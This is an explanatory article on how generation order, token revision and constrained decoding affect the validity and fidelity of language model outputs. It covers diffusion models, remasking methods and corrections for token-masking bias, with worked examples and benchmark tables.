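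Sudoku also suits this method because each puzzle has only one solution. The model chooses all the codes in a level independently, which is safe if the earlier levels leave only one possible answer. Once it has found a Sudoku's solution, it can fill in every cell at once. In prose, independent choices can mix parts of several good versions. One sample story introduces "a little dog named Sam" and then immediately calls Sam a big dog. Another output mentions an "operating operating system".

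The coarse levels also differ from the outline a careful writer would make. When Kumbong and colleagues fixed the first three of 12 levels for a children's story and generated the rest twice, the theme and main events mostly survived, but names and objects changed. A name has to stay the same throughout a story, so it belongs in the plan. Training optimized the early levels to help reconstruct the text, not to record what distant parts must share. Most of these models had only about 100 million parameters, and larger ones might avoid such obvious mistakes.

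### The outline as an early commitment

An outline can also be wrong, because the model commits to it before generating the details, just as it does when it writes an invoice's total before the line items.

Suppose a model has to write a conference budget of at most £10,000, with parts for the venue, food and travel. Each part costs £2,000, £3,000 or £4,000 with equal probability, independently of the others, and the model receives each cost only when it writes that part. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, 23 stay within the limit.

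A fixed outline might allot £3,000 to the venue, £3,000 to food and £4,000 to travel. This outline works only if neither the venue nor the food costs £4,000, which is true of 12 combinations. If the venue costs £4,000, food £2,000 and travel £3,000, the total is only £9,000, but the venue exceeds its £3,000 share.

One remedy is for the outline to allot £3,000 to each part and keep £1,000 in reserve for whichever part needs it. This works for 20 combinations, because any one part can cost £4,000. It fails when two parts cost £4,000 each and the other costs £2,000, although the total is exactly £10,000. The reserve also makes the parts depend on each other again, since two parts written in parallel might both use it.

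The other remedy is to let the model change the plan. If the venue and food cost £4,000 each, the model can reduce the allotment for travel to £2,000 and see whether that is enough. The plan then works whenever the costs fit the budget at all:

| Plan | Combinations that work, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Fixed allotments | 12 |
| Allotments with a reserve | 20 |
| Allotments that can change | 23 |

A model can easily replace a plan kept in notes, but if a budget's opening paragraph already states the old allotments, the model also has to revise that paragraph.

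The objection is weaker when the model chooses the details instead of discovering them. If it can pick from venues at all three prices, it can always find one that fits the allotment. The budget will be valid, but with these fixed allotments the model will never combine an expensive venue with cheap food, which reduces fidelity.

Planned diffusion's training data include up to 10 spare tokens in each part, so a part can end early, but it can't exceed its planned length. Quality fell when Israel and colleagues made the parts 50% longer or shorter than the model had planned.

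Current systems have difficulty staying within a budget. In the travel tasks of *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the best model produced a fully correct plan in only 35.0% of cases. Models often met most of the requirements but exceeded the budget or created a conflict in the schedule. The benchmark does not compare outlines with other methods.

### Outlines that change during writing

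Several systems for writing long texts let the outline change as they write. *Beyond Outlining* (2025) describes one that keeps dividing the task into smaller research, reasoning and writing tasks. Its tests on reports and stories measured the quality of the writing, not whether it met particular constraints.

DOME, the system in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024), adjusts a story's detailed outline during writing and keeps a record of events. In its evaluation, the rate of contradictions was 15.2% lower than when Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, the underlying model, wrote without it, and 27.3% lower than with Re3, an earlier planning method. The record of events may account for part of this reduction.

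With newer models, the benefit is less clear. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, compared DOME with direct writing and with their own system, which writes one scene at a time, checks it against a record of the story and repairs faulty sentences before continuing. They counted errors in matters such as the timeline, the characters and basic facts. These are the average error scores for stories with a target of 3,000 words, where lower is better:

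| Model | Direct writing | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

DOME helped one model and made the other two slightly or clearly worse. Each score covers only 20 stories, so a few errors could explain some of the differences. Li and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system. Their explanation is still plausible. The model may depart from the plan when it writes a scene, and unless the system checks the scene, later scenes will build on the mistake.

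## The case that revision matters more than order

A wrong digit, total or outline does lasting harm only if the model can't change it later. Some researchers therefore argue that the main weakness of left-to-right generation is that the model can't revise its choices, and that changing the order wouldn't fix this. Their strongest evidence is a Sudoku experiment in which accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 19.7% to 93.5% once the model could erase digits.

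Standard masked diffusion models also cannot revise a token once they have filled it in. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "failure to remask". Its example is a sentence that could begin with "They sell" or "She sells". A model that fills both blanks in one step can write "She sell" and then has to keep it.

### Writing, erasing, inserting and deleting

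Yang and colleagues propose "any-process generation", which gives a diffusion model four operations:

- Unmask fills a blank with a token.
- Remask turns a token back into a blank.
- Insert adds a new blank after any position.
- Delete removes a blank.

At every step, the model predicts a token for each position and outputs three yes-or-no signals, for remasking, inserting and deleting. To replace a word, the model remasks it and fills the blank again. If an invoice totals 6 and its first two prices are both 1, no last price is valid, but the model can erase one of those prices and continue.

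Erasing tokens saves space because the model can reuse their positions. A model that never erases and has room for S tokens can take at most S steps, because each step uses up at least one position. In each step, a network of fixed depth does work roughly proportional to S², since it compares every token with every other, so the model is limited to about S³ steps of ordinary computation in total. Yang and colleagues proved that a model that erases needs room only for what the computation has to remember at any one moment. If the room grows polynomially with the size of the problem, a model that never erases can solve only problems that take polynomial time, while one that erases can solve any problem that needs only polynomial memory, including satisfiability.

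Erasing text saves space but not time. A search of 10³⁰ steps might fit into a few thousand tokens, but at a million steps per second it would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. An autoregressive model can save space as a diffusion model does if a program deletes its old notes and keeps a summary of the current state.

A left-to-right model can easily imitate simple reordering, but Yang and colleagues argue that it can't easily imitate revision. Suppose the model records its changes as a list, such as "delete position 12" and "insert a blank after position 40". Each insertion or deletion shifts everything after it, so the model has to replay the list to find out what is now at position 50. They prove that a network of fixed depth can't always do this before it writes the next token, assuming an unproved conjecture about how hard it is to track positions. The model can avoid the problem by writing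 out the current text from time to time. They consider such records contrived, but a coding agent that reopens a file after editing it does much the same.

### Matching brackets by insertion

Yang and colleagues' bracket theorem concerns strings that are valid only if all their brackets cancel. Two neighbouring brackets of the same kind cancel if they face opposite ways, so both "()" and ")(" cancel. The string ")[](" is valid because "[]" cancels first, leaving ")(", which also cancels. The string "([)]" is invalid because no neighbours cancel.

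A left-to-right model writing a string of brackets that must all cancel can't reach a dead end, because it can always add the opposite brackets in reverse order. But it must give the end marker a positive probability when everything so far cancels and zero probability otherwise. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always tell whether everything cancels once the string is long enough and has two or more kinds of bracket. It must therefore exclude some valid strings or allow some invalid ones.

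A model that can insert text anywhere can easily generate a string of balanced brackets. It repeatedly picks a random place in the string and inserts a random pair of matching brackets there, side by side. The string is valid after every pair, so the model can stop after any of them, and this method can produce every valid string.

A left-to-right model could stay valid by writing only simple strings such as "()()()", so the theorem limits only how faithfully the model can reproduce the target distribution. The theorem does not cover ordinary program code, where a bracket must open before it closes, or models that can use notes to work out the cancellations. The insertion method also never erases anything, so, like the insertional sampler of Arnon and colleagues, it shows the value of choosing where to write but provides little evidence about the value of undoing mistakes.

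### Learning the steps of an algorithm

Yang and colleagues tested any-process generation on three tasks, and for each they trained the network on the individual steps of a known algorithm.

Their Sudoku network had 1.2 million parameters and reached 99.28% accuracy after training on only 100 puzzles. Kim and colleagues' best diffusion model reached 89.49% with 6 million parameters and 1.8 million puzzles. But the smaller network learned from about 2.5 million examples, because its training data included every step of a solver's search on each puzzle, about 25,000 steps on average. These examples showed it how to fill in a forced digit, mark a guess with a colour, mark a contradiction, erase everything that depended on the wrong guess, and try another digit. Kim and colleagues' models had no such records of wrong guesses, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from erasing.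 Erasing does save space, since the search fits into 324 tokens, whereas writing out the grid after each of 25,000 steps would take about 8 million.

The graph task allows a fairer comparison, because an autoregressive model learned the same algorithm from the same number of graphs, 100,000. The models had to remove as few connections as possible so that no path led from one given point to another. The autoregressive model wrote every change as an operation, a position and a value, followed by the final graph:

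| Points in the graph | Average tokens, any-process | Average tokens, autoregressive | Accuracy, any-process | Accuracy, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 932 | 100% | 90.32% |
| 5 | 81 | 1,375 | 100% | 43.04% |
| 6 | 114 | 2,083 | 100% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 270 | 4,915 | 99.92% | not given |

The autoregressive model's record did not restate the current graph until the end, so the model had to track many changes at once. Restating the graph after each round would have made the record longer but might have made it easier to learn.

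In the parity task, the model must determine whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. The any-process network deletes zeros and pairs of ones until at most one 1 remains. For example, 1101 becomes 01 and then 1, so the number of ones is odd. A longer input only requires more of these deletions. A network with about 200 parameters learned the method from four examples and was right on test sequences of every length. Autoregressive models trained on up to 10,000 examples to keep a running tally failed on sequences longer than those in training.

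Erasing therefore makes some algorithms much easier to carry out, but these networks did not have to discover the algorithms. Revision histories would be the closest equivalent to such training data for ordinary documents, and Yang and colleagues suggest them as a future source.

### Erasing at random

Other methods don't need a record of correct steps. ReMDM, a sampler by Wang and colleagues, works with diffusion models that are already trained. At each step it erases some of the written tokens at random, and the model fills them in again. With enough steps, its text came close in quality to that of an autoregressive model with the same architecture.

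The Sudoku result at the start of this section comes from Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model fills every blank with its most probable token.
2. The procedure blanks a random selection of positions, at first nearly all of them, and the model fills them again.
3. This repeats with the same number of blanks until the predictions stop changing or a limit is reached. The procedure then continues with fewer blanks.

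The model's accuracy on satisfiability problems rose from 86% to 98.5% without feedback from a program on whether its solutions were right. Training the model on its own errors brought accuracy to 99.3% on satisfiability and 97.5% on Sudoku.

Zhou and colleagues explain the improvement with a bound on the error after one round:

new error ≤ ρ × old error + ε

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intended distribution. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old error that remains after the blanking, and ε is the error the model adds when it fills the blanks. If ρ were always 0.5 and ε 0.1 bits, the upper limit on an error that started at 2 bits would fall to 1.1, then 0.65, and approach 0.2. More blanks lower ρ but usually raise ε, because the model has less text to work from. This is why the procedure starts with many blanks and ends with few.

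Sudoku and satisfiability suit this method because each rule involves only a few tokens. For example, the model can infer the ninth digit of a Sudoku row from the other eight. Random erasing is less likely to help with an exact word count, which depends on the whole text. The procedure also always picks the most probable token, so its accuracy doesn't measure how closely its outputs match the distribution of solutions when a problem has many.

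The result does not show that revision matters more than order. In experiments by Mohamud and colleagues, a diffusion model solved about 92% of ordinary Sudokus without revision when it filled the most certain cells first. A good order avoids many mistakes, and revision repairs some of those that remain but takes more computation.

### Editing in large diffusion models

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, built editing into block diffusion models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. The models replace a token they have already placed if a different token's probability exceeds a threshold. They learned to do this by training on restoring texts in which some tokens had been changed at random.

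In the basic version, the model edits only the block it is working on, so it can't correct the opening summary while writing a later chapter. An extended version lets the model also edit earlier blocks. This raised the larger model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.69 to 72.67, and its accuracy on logic-grid puzzles from 84.2% to 88.2%. The smaller model's average rose only from 57.63 to 58.24. The larger model also slowed from 5.82 to 5.14 tokens per pass through the network.

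*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) found that replacing a token directly often fails. In a sentence about medicine, LLaDA2.1 gave the wrong verb "eat" a probability of 0.41 and the right verb "take" only 0.25, so it kept "eat". In another case, it gave "water" a probability of 0.27 and the wrong word "gasoline" 0.16, but 0.27 was below the 0.5 threshold for replacement. The model can also replace a correct token with a wrong one to which it gives a high probability.

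Yao's method instead erases any token whose probability falls below 0.7 and fills the blank later, when more of the surrounding text may be right. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA2.1's smaller model gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Network passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 86.58% | 0.28 |
| LLaDA2.1's own editing | 89.54% | 0.26 |
| Replace improbable tokens | 89.39% | 0.26 |
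| Erase improbable tokens | 91.13% | 0.58 |
| Erase at random, at most 3 times per position | 89.76% | 1.35 |
| Erase at random, at most 8 times per position | 91.28% | 2.88 |

Random erasing can match targeted erasing, but it needed about five times as many passes. Across 17 benchmarks, Yao's method beat LLaDA2.1's own editing on 15, mostly by less than two points, and took 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes. Yao's method made almost no difference to Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, which had not been trained to make corrections.

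### Knowing what to erase

A model that revises its output has to find a mistake before it can repair it. *NAVIRA* (2026) describes one way to do this, taken from an earlier method called PRISM, in which each token's score is its probability given all the other tokens. A low score marks a token that does not fit its context.

For a global constraint, this score can reveal an error without locating it. Suppose an invoice lists prices of 2, 3 and 2 and a total of 6. Each number is impossible given the other three, so all four score zero. Changing any one of them would be enough to fix the sum. But if the model replaces all four at once, each with the value the other three require, it gets prices of 1, 2 and 1 and a total of 7. Each edit would have worked alone, but together they leave the total off by 3 instead of 1. And if the items really cost 2, 3 and 2, the only acceptable repair is to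 change the total.

*BackPlay* (2026) reduces this risk by erasing only a few tokens at a time, waiting for new context between rounds, and not erasing the same position again for a while. A model trained to correct random wrong tokens may miss its own mistakes, which are usually plausible, so *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trains a model to correct its own outputs. In Zhou and colleagues' puzzle tests, however, that method stopped improving after a few rounds of correction.

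*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating a fast draft and then editing it. If the model writes the draft of the three-price invoice in one step, the draft's error is at least 2.5 bits. Later edits can restore the lost connections between tokens because the model uses the whole previous draft as input for each edit.

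Their proof that such editing converges assumes that tokens depend only weakly on each other. For each token, they measure how much a change in each other token could affect it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and require these influences to add up to less than 1. In the invoice, changing any price always changes the required total, so the three prices have a combined influence of 3 on the total, and the proof does not cover this kind of constraint. Even where the proof applies, the edited texts may converge to the wrong distribution.

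Their first test had mixed results. After further training, a 16-billion-parameter model with editing raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 71.48 to 73.27. The whole increase came from GPQA, a science benchmark, because gains and losses on the other ten cancelled out. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 31.50 to 24.89. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, it fell from 77.26 to 75.97. The model also finalised only 1.05 tokens per step, down from 3.34, which removed most of the speed advantage of parallel decoding.

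### Revision by left-to-right models

An autoregressive model can revise its reasoning by writing more. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a diffusion model works through a problem about three footballers swapping positions. The model wrote that Claire ended up as striker, then wrote that two people can't both be striker, went through the last swap again and gave the right answer. It wrote the correction after the mistake, as an autoregressive model would in its notes. Bie and colleagues acknowledge that autoregressive models are less affected by accumulating errors and can correct themselves through long reasoning.

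A system can ask a model for a draft, check it, return a list of errors and ask for a new version. The model writes each version from left to right, but no version has to be final. Rewriting a whole text to fix a small error can be wasteful, since correcting one total in a 5,000-token report this way means generating another 5,000 tokens. Rewriting can also introduce new errors. If a rewrite has a 1% chance of spoiling each of 20 correct statements, it spoils at least one of them 18% of the time. The model can avoid both problems by writing only a short edit, such as "change the total to 7", provided that it identifies the right place. The story-writing system of Li and colleagues similarly repairs only the faulty sentences.

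Developers can also train an autoregressive model on records of searches that include wrong guesses, so that it learns to write that no digit fits and return to its last guess. The failed attempts then take up space in its notes unless a program removes them, and the model has to keep track of which guesses still stand. The autoregressive model in the graph experiment had a similar difficulty because it had to track a graph that its own edits kept changing.

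### What an external checker adds

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is valid. The random-erasing procedure left 6.5% of the hard Sudokus wrong. It can't identify them, because predictions can stop changing at a wrong solution. A short program can find the errors and have the model try those puzzles again. Feedback from such a program helped raise GPT-5.2's score in Waugh's puzzle tests.

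A system can also use an exact checker to discard every invalid draft and start again, which preserves the relative probabilities that the model gave to valid texts. When the model fills the invoice's four blanks in one step, the result is valid 19% of the time, so this method takes about five drafts on average. Repairing an invalid draft usually takes less computation but changes those probabilities. If only one draft in a million is valid, discarding drafts is impractical, and the system has to repair them or prevent the errors during generation.

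Many requirements on prose have no exact checker, so a language model has to judge whether they are met, for example whether a summary agrees with its chapters. Suppose two of a report's 100 statements are wrong, and the model flags both, along with 5% of the correct ones. That is about five correct statements and two errors, so most of the resulting revisions will change text that was already right.

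## Does blocking invalid tokens at every step solve the problem?

Constrained decoding can also prevent errors during generation, usually by blocking every token that would make a valid ending impossible. This can guarantee validity for many formally stated constraints, even with a model that would often break them, but it distorts the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. As a result, a model can write a wrong answer to which it gave a probability of only 0.2%. No efficient method can correct this distortion exactly for every model, but several approximate corrections work well.

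### Tracking what can still follow

The simplest tool for this is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a text token by token, changes state after each one, and accepts the text if it finishes in an approved state. For the invoice that starts with its total, the state can record how many prices are still to come and what they must add up to. Generation then works as follows:

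1. A program looks up the automaton's current state.
2. It sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid ending exists after that token.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It draws a token from these probabilities, and the automaton moves to its next state.

After the model writes a total of 6 and a first price of 1, the other two prices must add up to 5, so the program blocks 1 as the second price. Blocking every token that leads to a dead end ensures that every invoice adds up. Researchers call this token masking, which is unrelated to the blanks in masked diffusion.

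A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to any depth, because it has a fixed amount of memory. A context-free grammar can, because its rules can refer to themselves, as in "an expression may be an expression in brackets". Such grammars describe the syntax of most programming languages and data formats. OpenAI and Anthropic offer grammar or format enforcement commercially, as Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) note in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*.

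Blocking invalid tokens doesn't guarantee a valid output when there is a token limit. The usual test checks only that some valid ending exists, not that it fits within the limit. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 128 tokens to write function calls, short texts that tell a software tool what to do. With ordinary token masking, nearly 5% of the JSON outputs were invalid.

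A program can fix this by working backwards from the token limit and recording, for each state and number of remaining tokens, whether a valid ending of that length exists. It can then block an opening bracket if too few tokens would remain to close it. With this method, every output in the same test was valid. Generation took 1.10 times as long as with no constraint, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary token masking.

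### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

To preserve fidelity, a generator has to consider how likely a valid ending is after each token, and not only whether one exists. The correct probability of the next token is

p(token | text so far, valid ending) ∝ p(token | text so far) × p(valid ending | text so far, token)

The sign ∝ means the products must still be divided by their sum. Token masking replaces the second factor with 1 if a valid ending exists and 0 otherwise.

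Özgü and colleagues show the effect with strings of five bits. A string that starts with 0 must consist only of zeros, while a string that starts with 1 can continue in any way. That makes 1 + 16 = 17 valid strings. A model that gives all 32 strings the same probability should therefore write each valid one with probability 1/17. The first bit decides whether it does:

| First bit | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Correct probability | Probability with token masking |
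|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

With token masking, half of all outputs are 00000, more than eight times the correct share. After the first 0, the program has to block a 1 four times in a row, and each block doubles the probability of the remaining option. In general, token masking divides an output's original probability by the share of probability left unblocked at each step. An output's probability therefore increases most when the model had assigned high probability to the tokens that were blocked along the way.

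Token masking can distort the probabilities of valid outputs even when the constraint can be checked after every token. Suppose a model begins a verdict with "not" or "very" with equal probability. After "not" it writes "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10% of the time, and after "very" it always writes "good". If a rule forbids the word "bad", "not good" should make up about 9% of the outputs (0.05/0.55), because that is its share of the model's valid outputs. With token masking it makes up half of them, because every verdict that would have been "not bad" becomes "not good", which changes its meaning.

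In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in programming. They asked a model for a function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The model's first choice was "matrix_rank", which that version no longer has, and its second, with a probability of 19.21%, was the correct "linalg.matrix_rank". It gave only 0.20% to "matrix_power", which does something else. Token masking allowed "matrix_", because some valid names start that way, and then blocked "rank", to which the model gave 99.59% at that point. As a result, the model wrote "matrix_power" with a probability of 57.70%.

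### Why an exact correction is out of reach

The missing factor is a sum over all the ways in which a text could continue. Pachet and Roy's proof in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that such sums are hard to compute in general works by turning a logical formula into a small language model, whose next-token probabilities are all easy to compute. For the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", the model works like this:

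1. It writes four random bits, which stand for the truth values of A, B, C and D.
2. It checks the formula. If these values satisfy it, the model writes the end marker.
3. Otherwise it writes one of two filler tokens, with probability 1/2 each, and then the end marker.

Eleven of the 16 possible lists of values satisfy this formula, so the text has exactly five tokens, including the end marker, with probability 11/16. A method that computed this probability for every such model could therefore count the solutions of any formula. Counting solutions is the standard example of a #P-hard problem, and it is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. An efficient program that drew five-token texts in proportion to the model's probabilities would also find solutions efficiently, because every such text contains one.

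Finding the same model's most probable text is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the satisfiability problem. A text whose list satisfies the formula has a probability of 1/16. The filler tokens split the probability of every other list between two texts, which get 1/32 each. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the most probable text has a probability of 1/16.

The constraint in this proof is only a fixed length, which an automaton can check by counting. The problem is hard because the model's next token may depend on everything before it. Pachet and Roy point out two cases that remain easy. If the constraint fixes only the beginning of a text, the model can continue from there. If the model has a small, fixed number of states, a program can combine them with the automaton's states and compute all the sums by working backwards from the end. Requiring an exact number of syllables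 or a prescribed ending is hard in general, and so is filling a gap before existing text.

These are worst cases, and ordinary language models are not built from logical formulas. If valid outputs are common, it is enough to discard invalid ones and try again, which takes about one and a half attempts on average in the example above. But valid outputs can be rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar.

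### Learning from dead ends

Approximate corrections differ mainly in how they account for the chance of a valid ending. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns this chance from its earlier outputs. It starts by assuming that every unexplored beginning will lead to a valid ending, so it generates its first output the same way token masking does. Whenever it finds invalid tokens, it lowers its estimate for every beginning that leads to them, which improves later outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that it can need thousands of outputs before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, its first 100 outputs were further from the faithful distribution than those of token masking.

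AdapTrack uses such estimates to revise earlier tokens while it is still generating the output. When a new estimate lowers an earlier token's probability, AdapTrack keeps the token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise replaces it. In the five-bit example, it keeps a first 0 with probabilities of 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 as it encounters the four blocked bits. These multiply to 2/17, and since half of all attempts start with 0, the string 00000 makes up exactly 1/17 of the outputs. In the PyTorch example, it keeps the opening "matrix" less than 1% of the time.

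The proof for AdapTrack covers only the relative probabilities of outputs that the method has explored. AdapTrack can still favour an unexplored branch with many dead ends, because it assumes that unexplored branches have none. Going back also requires that the user has not yet seen the text, or that the system can retract it. Li and colleagues found that going back 2 to 8 tokens gave most of the benefit on their tasks, so a short delay before showing text might be enough there.

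### Weighing several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several drafts in parallel, masking invalid tokens in each. After every token, it multiplies a draft's weight by the share of probability that the mask left unblocked. It then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. A five-bit draft that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the four remaining steps, which exactly offsets the extra probability that masking gave it. The outputs approach the faithful distribution as the number of drafts grows, but with few drafts the method may drop all the good ones before their weights differ from those of the bad ones.

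Dang and colleagues reduce the number of drafts by looking ahead. They train a hidden Markov model, a simple text model that remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, to imitate the language model. Combining this simple model with an automaton gives the easy case of Pachet and Roy, so a program can compute exactly the simple model's chance of a valid ending. They use that chance to guide the language model's choice of tokens. The imitation can be crude, because the weights correct the remaining errors. With a single draft the weights can't correct them, and accuracy in a test on database queries was 56.2%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary token masking.

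Markov chain sampling needs only one output at a time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a valid output x, cut it at some point, and write a new ending with token masking. They accept the new version y with probability

min(1, [P(y) · q(x | y)] / [P(x) · q(y | x)])

Here P is the model's original probability and q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current output is x. The total probability of all valid outputs, which nobody can compute efficiently, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

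In the five-bit example, suppose each new version is generated from scratch. A move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1 is always accepted, while a move back to 00000 is accepted one time in 16. The share of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step and to 6.9% after five, close to the correct 5.9%.

### Learning the correction in advance

A parser's state contains useful information about what may follow. Özgü and colleagues collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar, check which are valid, and train a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state, the unfinished word and the candidate token. During generation, they multiply the probability of each token the mask allows by this prediction. Their simplest full version took at most five minutes to train and ran slightly faster than token masking alone, probably because it avoided some unnecessarily long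 continuations. The model's estimate is only an average, since two texts can leave the parser in the same state and still have very different chances of ending in a valid output.

Another approach is to change the language model. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that training can't reach the faithful distribution in every case, by an argument close to the satisfiability theorem of Lin and colleagues. They therefore train a model to approximate the distribution and discard the invalid outputs that remain. The divergence of the trained model from the faithful distribution, measured in bits, then has exactly two parts:

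divergence before discarding = divergence after discarding + log₂(1 / share of outputs accepted)

If the trained model is 3 bits away, at least one output in eight is valid, and the accepted outputs are at most 3 bits away. Training that reduces the model's distance tightens both limits.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) aims instead to make the constrained output more useful. It has a model write valid outputs and trains it with two rewards. The first favors outputs that are probable given the input. The second favors outputs from which the original model could best reconstruct the input, which discourages bland answers that would fit any input. Training needs no correct answers and adds no computation to later generation, but it has to start again if the grammar changes.

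### What the corrections cost and achieve

The following results come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods against each other:

| Correction | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-aligned decoding | 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for token masking | Average divergence of 0.35 on 14 grammars, compared with 0.16 for token masking |
| Parser-based correction | 2.5 seconds per output, after training once per grammar | Average divergence of 0.04 on the same grammars |
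| Sequential Monte Carlo | Eight drafts | 67.2% of database queries correct, compared with 59.8% with one draft |
| The same with a hidden Markov model | Eight drafts, each token 3 to 10 times slower in a speed test, and a few hours of training | 69.1% of the same queries correct |
| Markov chain sampling | Up to ten more generations per output | Test files reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3% for token masking |
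| AdapTrack | About 60% more calls to the model | 54.9% of function names correct, compared with 18.4% for token masking |
| GrammarRL | Training for each task and grammar | Average gain of 9.8 points over token masking on three tasks |

Özgü and colleagues stopped grammar-aligned decoding after 100 outputs per grammar because it was slow, so its figure might improve with more time. Their own correction was less convincing on database queries, where it helped with three of the four they tried. Token masking did better on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables.

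The result for AdapTrack comes from a task designed to expose the problem. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B had to name TensorFlow functions whose names became longer in a newer version. In 1,000 real programs that used such functions, AdapTrack raised accuracy from 35.6% to 49.3%, a smaller but still large gain.

Reproducing a model's own probabilities more faithfully does not always make outputs more useful, and it has little value if those probabilities are a poor guide to quality. In the SQLite test, the version of Markov chain sampling that reached the most code was the least faithful of the three, although the differences were small. Tuccio and colleagues tried a form of sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts on translating English into a written notation for sign language. It scored 0.236 on the overlap measure BLEU, while token masking that picked the most probable token at each step scored 0.339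 and GrammarRL scored 0.554.

### Filling several blanks at once

Token masking assumes that all the text before the current token is already filled in. When a model decodes tokens in parallel, tokens that are each possible on their own can break a rule together. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a number that could be "1." or ".1" but comes out as ".." when the model fills both places independently.

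The independence also makes the problem easier, because within one step the model's prediction for each place doesn't depend on the tokens chosen for the others. A program can work backwards through the automaton, add up the probability of all valid ways to fill the remaining places from each state, and then draw a complete valid text from left to right. The diffusion model keeps some of these tokens, blanks the others and repeats the procedure.

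An earlier method, *DINGO* (2025), uses the same kind of backward and forward calculation to find the most probable valid way to fill a block. That problem is NP-hard for a general autoregressive model but easy here because the model predicts the tokens in a block independently. Dang and Ermon's method can also sample varied outputs.

Repeatedly splitting the text in half speeds up the calculation. Once the program has chosen the automaton's state at the midpoint, the two halves no longer affect each other, so it can process them in parallel. For 256 tokens, this takes about 8 rounds instead of 256. The sequential version more than doubled the generation time, while the parallel one added 4%.

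The sampling is exact only within a step. If a model fills all four blanks of the three-price invoice at once with Dang and Ermon's method, the total always matches the prices, but a total of 6 appears in 49 cases out of 141, or 35%, instead of the correct 26%. The model's separate prediction for the total already gives 6 the highest probability because more lists of prices add up to 6 than to any other total, and the method then counts those lists again. In the five-bit example, by contrast, the bits are independent, and a single step gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17.

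Context-free grammars need another method. For each proposed token, Mündler and colleagues check whether the remaining gaps in the text could still be filled to make it valid. For example, the unfinished program "int … { … 2; }" can be completed as "int main() {return 2;}". Their method uses an automaton to describe the existing pieces and gaps, then combines it with the grammar to check whether any text fits both. If none does, the method rejects the token and the model proposes another.

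This made almost all outputs syntactically correct and raised the share that also worked correctly by up to 7%, and generation took less than twice as long on average. But the check allows gaps of any length, even though a diffusion model may have only a few blanks left to fill. A proposal can therefore pass and still leave too little room for a valid output, much as with a token limit. Dang and Ermon also object that the model may have to propose many tokens before one passes. Their own method, however, can't handle full context-free grammars, and neither can DINGO. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes this limitation as serious for realistic uses.

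### Does a required format make answers worse?

Dang and Ermon's results show how much depends on the task. The table gives the accuracy of Dream-7B when it always chose the most probable token and when it drew tokens at random:

| Task | Most probable, free | Most probable, constrained | Random, free | Random, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 63.9% | 71.5% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
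| The same calls in Python format | 22.4% | 69.7% | 2.8% | 67.8% |
| Sudoku with four rows | 36.4% | 92.4% | 4.7% | 91.9% |
| Countdown | 53.6% | 100% | 35.2% | 100% |
| Database queries | 52.7% | 53.0% | 15.5% | 52.1% |
| School mathematics with symbols | 39.9% | 40.2% | 15.0% | 38.0% |

The constraint helped most where the model could produce the right content but not the right format. Without the constraint, Dream did far worse in Python format than in JSON on the same calls, but with it the two results were almost equal. The perfect score on Countdown is less impressive because the automaton itself required correct arithmetic and the right final number. On Sudoku, the automaton enforced only the layout and the given digits.

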